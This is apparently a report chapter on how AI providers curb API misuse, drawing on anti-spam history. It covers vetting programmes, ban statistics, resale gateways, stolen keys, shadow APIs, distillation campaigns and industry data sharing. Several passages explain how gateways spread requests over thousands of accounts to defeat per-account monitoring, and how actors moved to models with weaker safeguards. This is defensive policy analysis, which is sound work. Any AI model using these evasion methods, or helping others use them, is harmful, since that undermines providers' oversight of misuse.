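In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added further tiers. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a finished program without its source code. OpenAI wanted clear criteria and increasingly automated checks because it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

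By November OpenAI had become more cautious with its strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a system trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), customers must be admitted to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest access programme, and then approved separately for the model.

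Vetting reduces the share of malicious users before any filter runs. Suppose 1 applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and vetting rejects 99% of malicious applicants and half of the honest ones. Only about 1 in 500,000 of those admitted is then malicious. The real share is higher, since criminals have a strong reason to apply, but the provider can still relax its filters for this group with much less risk. It can also keep strict filters for everyone else, because professionals whom the filters obstruct can apply for vetted access.

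The main drawback is that half of honest applicants fail. A small hospital may need more help with its defences than a large bank, yet have nobody with the time or credentials to apply. If the programme is very small, most defenders must use weaker tools while attackers look for a way around the restrictions or use another company's model. OpenAI's broader scheme therefore seems better for moderately dangerous tools, while something closer to Glasswing's short list seems better for the most powerful ones.

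Attackers can also get access through an approved organisation. They may find it easier to steal an employee's login than to invent a convincing security firm, which is presumably why OpenAI requires Daybreak Red customers to use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. OpenAI also warns that it may restrict access where it keeps no data or where another company's platform hides the user, since vetting is worth less if nobody can see what users do with their access.

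The same approach could work for biology, where a university or company can vouch for its scientists, but a good record is weaker evidence there. eBay's score was based on an enormous number of messages, and one bad mailing would have done little harm. A scientist who plans a single catastrophic act may have an excellent record beforehand, so the provider still needs to monitor people it has approved.

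### Anthropic's ban figures

Providers also ban ordinary accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, almost eight times as many, in the first half of 2026.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
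|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The totals cover all of Anthropic's products, so many of these accounts may never have used the API. Anthropic doesn't say how many belonged to account farms, and a single farm could have run thousands of them. The jump could reflect more abuse, better detection, stricter rules or more users. Anthropic added breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions to its published grounds for bans between August 2025 and January 2026, so the same wording applies to the last two rows and the change doesn't explain the jump.

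The last column covers only the people who appealed, about 3.5% of those banned in 2026, so it doesn't show what share of all bans were mistakes. Some honest customers never appeal because they don't notice the ban, give up or switch to another provider. Some abusers appeal because they have nothing to lose. When Twitter carried out its mass ban, only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked to be reinstated, and Twitter's staff found that 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts.

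The true share of mistaken bans could therefore be very different. If everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won, the 42,000 reversals mean that 0.4% of bans were mistakes. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the share was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. Neither number is a false positive rate in the usual sense, which is the share of honest accounts that a provider bans, because calculating that also requires the number of honest accounts. The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% doesn't prove that Anthropic became less accurate either, because its reviewers may have become more lenient or more of the appeals may have come from honest customers.

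Email researchers found a better way to measure filtering mistakes. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) describes a survey in which researchers signed up for many legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox. Gmail lost 2.97% of them, down from an unusual peak of 44% in the previous quarter, and Hotmail lost 18.2%. Newsletters look more like spam than personal letters do, so these rates were probably higher than for mail in general, but the researchers knew that every message was wanted.

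A provider could do something similar by letting trusted outsiders run ordinary accounts for legitimate security or biology work and counting how many of those accounts it bans. It could also have staff investigate a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. If 200 bans in a sample of 2,000 were mistakes, the true share would probably be between about 9% and 11%. This estimate would be much better than any in the table, although the staff would sometimes be wrong too.

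### Undoing a mistake

Wrongly filtering an email usually affects only that message. The recipient can often fix the mistake by finding the email in the spam folder and clicking "Not Spam", which also improves the sender's reputation. Many people rarely look in that folder, as Taylor and colleagues admit, so some important mail still goes unread. If the server rejects the message outright, the sender at least gets an error and can telephone instead.

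A wrongful ban stops all of a customer's requests at once. If the customer runs an application, it may stop working for a million users. Nobody outside the provider can reverse the decision, and the customer may not know what evidence they need to rebut. They can move to another provider, but rebuilding software around a different model takes time, and the new provider will treat them as a newcomer.

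Providers therefore have good reason to use milder measures first where the suspected harm is modest. They could lower an account's limits, block one end user of an application, or send doubtful requests to a weaker model while somebody reviews the case. But if an account appears to be attacking a hospital, the provider should suspend it first and review the case quickly afterwards, because even a day's delay could be disastrous.

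Having people quickly review appeals is affordable even at Anthropic's scale. It received 398,000 appeals in six months, or about 2,200 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 370 hours a day, or 46 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans the same way would take about 1,300 people, so most bans will probably remain automatic, and the appeal will be the first time a person looks at the case.

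## Resellers and stolen access

Bans, limits and approved-user programmes all apply to accounts, and a single account can carry requests from hundreds of people the provider has never checked. Mail services faced this problem in the 1990s, when spammers sent messages through other people's servers.

### Open relays and what replaced them

Early mail servers forwarded messages for strangers because many computers were online for only part of the day or could reach only a few others. A message often passed through several servers, and each operator relied on the others to carry it. Common mail software relayed messages for anyone by default.

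A spammer could give an open relay one copy of an advertisement and a long list of recipients, and the relay would deliver it to them. The relay also hid the spammer, because the connection to the receiving server came from the relay. If the relay belonged to a university that sent thousands of legitimate emails a day, refusing its connections meant losing those emails too.

Blocklist operators accepted that loss. They tested suspected servers by trying to send a message through them, and listed any that forwarded it. When other sites began refusing the university's mail, its staff complained to whoever ran the server, who could usually fix the problem by changing a setting. In 1998 Sendmail, then the most widely used mail server program, stopped relaying for strangers by default. ORDB, a well-known list of open relays, closed in 2006, when most spammers had stopped using them.

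Spammers had moved from open relays to botnets of hijacked home computers. Blocklisting a home computer put little pressure on its owner, who didn't run a mail server and rarely knew about the infection. Internet providers regained some control by blocking direct connections from home computers to outside mail servers. Customers then had to send mail through the provider's own server, which could check and limit it. Closing the relays didn't end spam, but it left spammers relying on breaking into computers, which is a crime almost everywhere.

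### The trade in resold access

Similar intermediaries now sell access to AI models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", servers outside China that forward Chinese developers' requests to models whose makers don't serve the country. Their operators advertise on shopping sites and messaging apps, and some charge as little as 10% of the official price.

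A transfer station is a gateway, a server that spreads customers' requests over a pool of accounts. Several separate trades supply these stations. Account farms provide the accounts, and phone-verification services rent out the numbers needed to open them. Identity brokers provide forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass an ID check in person. Other suppliers deal in stolen API keys, unused quotas or promotional credits. Most of these businesses do only one or two of the jobs. If a provider shuts down one gateway, the gateway's suppliers and customers are still there, and Qian says a new one can open within hours.

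Promotional credits help explain the low prices. In July 2026 Amazon offered new cloud customers $100 in credit, which they could spend on Claude among other things. A reseller who sells that credit at 10% of the official price gets $10, and keeps nearly all of it after paying 26 cents to pass an American phone check. The reseller would lose about $20 if they also had to pay a real person $30 to pass an ID check. Thirty dollars is roughly the top price for iris scans on the black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project. Cloud companies could make this trade much less attractive by checking identities before they give credit.

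Some resellers also make money by serving a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. They can also save customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from selling these records, but she couldn't verify how common the practice is. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that much of her evidence comes from interviews and is circumstantial. However, Anthropic has since accused one Chinese lab of buying such records.

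The login-security company Okta studied several of these services in the summer of 2026 and found discounts of 70–90%. One charged 5–15% of the official price per token, and a page its operators had left exposed showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta also logged more than 105,000 automated attempts, from 251 internet addresses, to sign up for an AI video service that offered free trials. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, says these attempts came within one month, or about 3,500 a day, but Okta's technical account gives dates three years apart, which would mean fewer than 100 a day. Neither account gives the number that succeeded.

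Stolen access costs a reseller even less, because somebody else gets the bill. Kirk mentions a software architect who was charged $25,000 for use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Okta found 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services in one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, and 164 of the tokens hadn't expired when the data appeared online. Microsoft has sued Storm-2139, a group that sold stolen access.

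Other projects repackage the free access that many chatbots offer on the web. Their software passes requests from other programs to a chatbot as if a person were typing them. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects of this kind, drawing on 64 AI services. Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. One project used the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as a free programming assistant.

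Most of the projects (93%) began in 2026. That suggests very rapid growth, though probably less than the figure implies, because these projects stop working when a service changes its website, and their creators may delete them. The number of projects also doesn't show how much people use them. Ten projects had received 89% of the group's "stars", which users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, give to software they like.

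### How a gateway defeats account monitoring

When a request arrives through a gateway, the provider sees the gateway's address and one of its accounts, but not the customer. The customer's next request may come through a different account.

This undermines Greenblatt's plan for catching people who seek help with biological weapons, because the plan relies on banning a user after monitors catch a single request. If a user sends 100 harmful requests through a gateway with thousands of accounts, monitors that flag 5% of them will catch about five, but probably on five different accounts. The provider may ban all five, cutting off some of the gateway's honest customers, while the dangerous user continues through the remaining accounts. Qian makes the same point about terrorists, who could use the same route as Chinese programmers seeking cheap coding help.

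Honest customers also make a gateway's traffic look normal. Most of them seem to be students, academics, hobbyists and programmers, so the provider mostly sees ordinary work. Open relays had the same advantage, but their operators were careless rather than complicit, and they had honest mail to lose if they were blocked. A transfer station's operator already expects to lose accounts and sets prices to cover the losses.

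### What the customers get

Customers of these services have a reason to leave because they often don't get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, examined what it calls "shadow APIs", which resell access with their own keys, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose how they reach the model. The definition excludes cloud platforms and open intermediaries such as OpenRouter.

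The researchers began with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for other code that contained the same web addresses, which brought the total to 17 services used in 187 papers. Of those papers, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four services have since closed.

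Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services. They asked each advertised model questions chosen to distinguish between models and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 models tested, 11 failed this identity check, and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. A failed check doesn't prove that a seller swapped the model, and the researchers don't extend these results to the other 14 services. But a gap of about 47 percentage points is hard to explain by chance, so some published research may describe the wrong model.

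A low price seems to be a warning sign. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The sample was small and not random, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. Results also changed when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, so a service that passes once may fail later. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers confirmed that one of the five charged for the extra tokens.

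### The distillation campaigns

Gateways are also useful for copying a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

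The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an honest programmer could easily exceed in a week. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have affected an account with average use. Some accounts were much busier. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each, but even that is modest if spread over a few weeks.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skills. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. In some cases, Anthropic used request metadata to identify particular employees. Resellers made the campaigns harder to detect. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

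The campaigns continued. In a letter of June 10, which Reuters reported, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. In September, Anthropic published much larger figures, which overlap with those in the letter, and extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies, giving totals for five of them.

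| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account. A limit of 100 a day per account would have required about 30,000 accounts for the same volume. At $5 each, they would have cost about $150,000, which Alibaba could easily afford. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently using the same resellers.

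The other two companies used the resale market differently. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that didn't disclose the connection. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect customers' conversations.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. One customer, an engineer working for a Chinese state-owned company, included internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms in requests, without knowing that they would go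 to Anthropic, an American company.

Better safeguards on one model moved some of the activity to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Anthropic's filters spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, according to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees thought those had weaker safeguards.

### How far the accusations can be trusted

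Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry made outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's commerce ministry had rejected earlier American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, saying that they "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*).

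Some independent researchers were sceptical too. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that several saw no evidence of distillation and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

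On September 8, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies, alleging that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their development strategy (Caixin Global, 2026). This adds some weight to the earlier accusations, though the US government is not a neutral source, given its rivalry with China.

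Anthropic's account of the resellers fits what Qian, Okta and the academic studies found separately. There is therefore little reason to doubt that large pools of fake accounts exist, even though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders can't check its logs. The attribution to particular companies depends much more on Anthropic's word. It is even harder to tell how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure that. For a provider deciding how to control resale, the existence of the fake accounts matters most.

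### What closing the relays would mean here

Complaining to a transfer station's operator won't make it behave, but a provider can set conditions for every business that passes on other people's requests. Each reseller would have to be a company with a verified owner, disclose how it reaches the model, label each request with a stable end-user identifier, and remove a user when the provider has good evidence of abuse. A reseller that refused would lose access.

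The provider could then judge a reseller by its customers' behavior, much as Gmail judges bulk senders by their spam rate. A reseller with many confirmed cases of abuse would get lower limits for all its traffic, which would give it a reason to check new customers itself. The provider should count confirmed cases and not automatic flags, because flags would penalize a reseller for legitimate work by customers such as biology laboratories.

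A dishonest reseller could still invent identifiers, and MiniMax's shell company shows that registration papers don't prove good intentions. Providers can use the blocklist operators' test by buying access from a suspicious service, sending a distinctive request through it, and searching their own logs for the account that carried the request. If a gateway spreads requests at random over 20,000 accounts, 1,000 test requests would expose about 975 of them. The provider could then search for other accounts with the same registration patterns, as Twitter did with its fake accounts, but it would have to repeat both steps as the merchants obtained new accounts.

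These rules may help mainly through the businesses that comply. An account that seems to serve hundreds of people could belong to a homework app or a transfer station. Once legitimate applications label their users, unlabelled traffic from many people becomes much better evidence of illicit resale. Anthropic already makes some accounts that show signs of resale verify their identity, and bans those that don't. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so it can act against them all together.

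Resellers who lose their fake accounts will probably rely more on stolen ones, as spammers did when the relays closed. Kirk recommends that customers cap spending on each key and restrict its use to their own internet addresses, which would make a stolen key nearly useless elsewhere. Internet providers did something similar with home computers. If the architect with the $25,000 bill had capped spending at $500 a month, the thief would have got very little. Model providers could cap every new key by default and let customers raise the limit, which would inconvenience them much less than an ID check.

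Large cloud platforms are resellers too and need similar rules, because pursuing small gateways will achieve little if big platforms let the same customers in. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's ban on organisations majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions also covers access through cloud services. Yet Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, allegedly still got access through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure.

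### Honest users with nowhere else to go

When the mail relays closed, honest users lost almost nothing because they could send mail through their own internet provider. But a student in Shanghai who loses a transfer station has no lawful way to use Claude. Most of the researchers whose papers used shadow APIs worked in places such as China where access is restricted, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that access restrictions can harm legitimate developers without stopping determined people.

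The restrictions also create much of the demand for the gateways, and the ordinary traffic this brings hides distillation and worse abuse. If providers offered these users a supervised service, perhaps with an older model and with approved universities responsible for their own staff, some would leave the gateways. Others would stay, because many use the gateways for the 90% discount. Anthropic also gives national security as its reason for not selling to China, and the Chinese government could put pressure on a supervised service there. The case for lawful access is much stronger for countries excluded for less serious reasons, such as the cost of local compliance.

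Lawful resellers also need protection from overly heavy rules. A two-person company that sells a translation tool can't run a compliance department, so such rules would leave only the largest cloud platforms able to resell models. Google reserves its strictest email rules for bulk senders. A model provider could likewise ask the developer of a small application for only a random code for each user and a contact address, then add audits and checks on the business as its traffic grows. The provider would have to count the traffic of related companies together, since anyone who can run 20,000 accounts can also register a few dozen small firms.

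## Sharing abuse data and pressure on lax providers

A reseller that loses its accounts with one provider can take its customers to another, which usually doesn't know why the reseller left. Spammers used to move between hosting companies in the same way, until mail operators began sharing data on the abuse they had seen.

### How mail operators pooled what they knew

The best-known blocklists come from Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation that Steve Linford founded in Britain in 1998. It publishes separate lists of addresses that spammers control, of hijacked computers, and of home connections that have no reason to send mail directly to other people's servers. Spamhaus also kept a public register of spam gangs, with their aliases and the evidence against them. A gang qualified for the register once at least three internet providers had terminated its service for serious spamming. Hosting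 companies could check the register before accepting a new customer.

When someone clicks "Report Spam", their mail service can send a report to the network the message came from, so that network learns of complaints about its own customers. The standard report format, which dates from 2010, has a short explanation for people, fields for software (such as the type of complaint and the sending address), and a copy of the message or its headers. A host that gets 500 reports about one customer in a morning can cut the customer off that afternoon.

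Much of this cooperation depended on people who knew and trusted each other. Since 2004, an industry group now called the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) has brought together mail services, internet providers, security companies and bulk senders. Members discuss current abuse in closed meetings and publish recommendations, such as blocking mail sent directly from home computers.

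### Why hosts evicted spammers

None of this would have achieved much if hosting companies had ignored it, and they had a reason to, because spammers pay them. Suppose a company earns $20,000 a month from honest customers and $2,000 from a spammer. While the spammer annoys only strangers, the company makes more money by doing nothing. But if a blocklist adds the company's whole range of addresses, mail from its honest customers bounces too. If that would drive away more than $2,000 a month of honest business, or 10%, the company loses less by evicting the spammer.

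The pressure was controversial because it works by hurting people who have done nothing wrong. SPEWS, an anonymous blocklist of the early 2000s, often listed a spammer's network neighbours as well as the spammer. Its operators gave no contact details, so a listed small business could only appeal by posting in a public discussion group.

Spamhaus was easier to reach, but it also had disputes. In 2007 it asked nic.at, Austria's domain registry, to remove domains that a phishing gang was using. The registry said this would break Austrian law, and Spamhaus blocklisted the registry's mail servers for several days. A private foreign organisation was punishing a national registry for how it read its own country's law. The courts did little to check Spamhaus. e360 Insight, an American marketing company that Spamhaus had listed, won $11.7 million by default in 2006 after Spamhaus stopped defending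 the case. By 2011 the appeal court had cut the award to $3.

Mail services choose which blocklists to use, so defenders of blocklists argue that a careless operator will lose its users. This does restrain operators, but it works slowly, and the people harmed by a mistaken listing don't choose the list.

### Rival firms that kept their lists to themselves

Banks hire "take-down" companies to get phishing websites removed. The companies expected to do this within a few hours, but the average site lasted a few days, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. In 2008 Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton attributed much of the delay to companies not sharing what they knew.

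Tyler Moore and his colleagues studied six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two take-down companies with about 50 to 100 client banks each, and monitored the sites to see when they disappeared. More than a third of the pages imitating a bank were unknown to the company the bank had hired, Moore told Harvard Magazine (*Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*).

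Phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them never learned of them, according to a post by Clayton quoted in 4xsecurityteam's *Lack of phishing attacks data sharing puts $300M at stake annually* (2008). When the company learned of a site later than someone else did, the delay averaged two days (CircleID, 2008). Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year "at risk" (reproduced by Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008). He called the underlying model "rough and ready", and not all the money at risk is lost, because banks stop some fraudulent transfers. But the estimate covers only two companies' data, so the total for the industry could be higher.

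Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* explains that Moore and Clayton proposed that the companies give competitors their raw, unverified lists of phishing sites. Each company would then pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. Moore tried to persuade them and failed, although antivirus companies already shared their data. A company that spends more on finding phishing sites would give rivals its advantage unless they paid for the data. Model providers should find sharing easier in this respect, because customers rarely choose a model for its provider's list of abusers.

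### What AI companies share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary March 2025 agreement that all the members signed.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement lets members share information about flaws, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards; threats, including suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons. Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported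 that members had exchanged information about security flaws, as well as collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and planned to try sharing with other AI companies. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures, such as how many abusive accounts members closed because of a tip.

AI developers have gone further in sharing data about distillation than about other kinds of abuse. Anthropic gives technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and some of its partners confirmed they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect distillation. The cooperation was more limited than the headline implies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*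 reports that the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified to Congress that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed competition law. The Forum's members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any startups.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that the six Chinese companies they accused in September deliberately spread their work over several providers and automatically switch routes when one blocks them. Because this leaves any one provider with too narrow a view, the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see.

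The benefit could be even larger for low-volume misuse. If monitors flag 5% of harmful requests, a person gets 19 answers on average before being caught. Someone who switches providers after each ban would therefore get about 95 answers from five providers, close to the hundred in Greenblatt's example. If the first provider warned the others and they could recognise the person, they would get only about 19.

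Companies publish much of what they share about cyber misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least seven reports on malicious use that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025. Small providers outside the Forum can read such reports, but so can attackers, and a report may come out months after the attack.

### Reports to the authorities

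Anthropic has also reported individual users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes a man who told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. He later said he had been joking. About six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and Anthropic reported her too. Brinsa objects that Anthropic had published no threshold for such reports. Publishing a rough threshold seems reasonable, since customers would know what could get them reported without learning how the company detects threats.

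Reports to a government can have large consequences for the company concerned. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Amazon told the US government about the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a fellow member of the Forum, and its tip led to the export controls that took the model offline. Amazon may well have been right to report it. But the Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulators, and a provider that finds a flaw in its own model now has an example of what might follow if it shares what it found.

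### The legal risk of talking to rivals

Under American competition law, an agreement between rivals can be illegal even if they mean well, and lawyers often can't say in advance which agreements are safe. Just Security calls this a central obstacle to cooperation. Its authors helped develop a bill on the subject and rely partly on off-the-record remarks by employees, but Meserole's testimony supports their claim. Companies had the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. The competition authorities issued a reassuring statement in April 2014, but it didn't settle the matter, and Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015.

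The new bill would do something similar for AI. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) announced it on July 23. Companies could share information about six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The six don't include ordinary fraud. If sued, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed risks.

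The bill's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption, which would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A less ambitious bill, described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), may pass more easily. Under it, the standards agency NIST would help companies counter distillation.

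### Nobody can refuse a lax provider's text

Even perfect sharing of abuse data wouldn't make a provider act on it. Email hosts acted because other networks could refuse their mail, and model providers face no similar pressure. A scam letter written by a model arrives from the scammer's mail server with no sign of which model wrote it, so Gmail can't refuse text from a careless provider, and that provider's honest customers don't suffer. An AI agent that visits websites from the provider's own computers is a partial exception, because a website can block those computers.

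Complaint reports mostly fail for the same reason. Malware that calls a model while it runs is easier to trace, because it often contains an API key that a security company can send to the provider.

The provider also earns money from the abuse. In the earlier scam example, it collects 20 cents for tokens that help bring in $5 from victims. A provider that sells mainly to banks will probably give up the 20 cents to avoid a scandal, but a little-known provider with anonymous customers may find that loose rules attract business. Abusers do compare providers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu switched to models that its employees thought had weaker safeguards.

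### What could take the place of refused mail

Making providers pay for some of the harm would change this calculation. If a provider had to compensate victims in 4% of those scam conversations, it would pay out as much as it earned from all of them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft bill from October that would make it easier to sue AI developers. But tracing even 4% of scams to a particular model would be hard, and a provider liable for every misuse would refuse many honest customers. A duty to take reasonable precautions, such as acting promptly on a credible report, seems better. Regulators would also need to back it in the worst cases, because no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

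Cloud platforms could require every developer whose model they sell to label end users, answer abuse reports within a day and accept outside tests. This is probably the closest match to a blocklist, since a developer removed from a large platform would lose honest customers too. But the platforms earn money from each request, some own shares in the developers they would be policing, and a platform is unlikely to remove its own model.

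Large customers have fewer conflicts of interest. A government or hospital group could choose to buy only from providers that meet a standard for handling abuse. Careless providers would then lose legitimate business, as careless mail hosts did. This would have little effect on providers that weren't trying to sell to such customers.

All of these measures need a way to tell lax providers from careful ones. Ban totals are useless for this, because a provider that never looked for abuse could truthfully report none. Outside testers could open accounts, attempt a fixed set of harmless imitations of abuse, and publish how many each provider caught. They could also measure how long an account survives after somebody reports it, much as Moore and Clayton measured how long phishing sites stayed online.

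Someone would have to run those tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch an AI safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body would have the expertise to run the tests, but if it also tested smaller competitors, they would have good reason to doubt the results.

The US government can apply pressure directly. In June it got OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). That restriction depended on how capable the model was, so it gives a careless provider of weaker models no reason to improve.

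### Shared lists of banned customers

Providers could go further and check every new customer against a shared list of everyone any of them has banned. Spamhaus's register is a precedent, but it covered a few hundred gangs at most, and each had been evicted at least three times and had the evidence against it published. A list of AI bans could have millions of entries, most of them made by software.

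Wrongful bans would matter much more if AI providers enforced each other's bans. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban 1 in 1,000 honest customers, and their mistakes are independent. Today, an honest customer who uses all five would almost certainly keep access to at least four. With shared enforcement, about 5 in 1,000 of these customers would lose access to all five, and a programmer could lose their job as a result. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If those bans had been shared, each reversal would have had to reach the other providers as fast as the original ban did.

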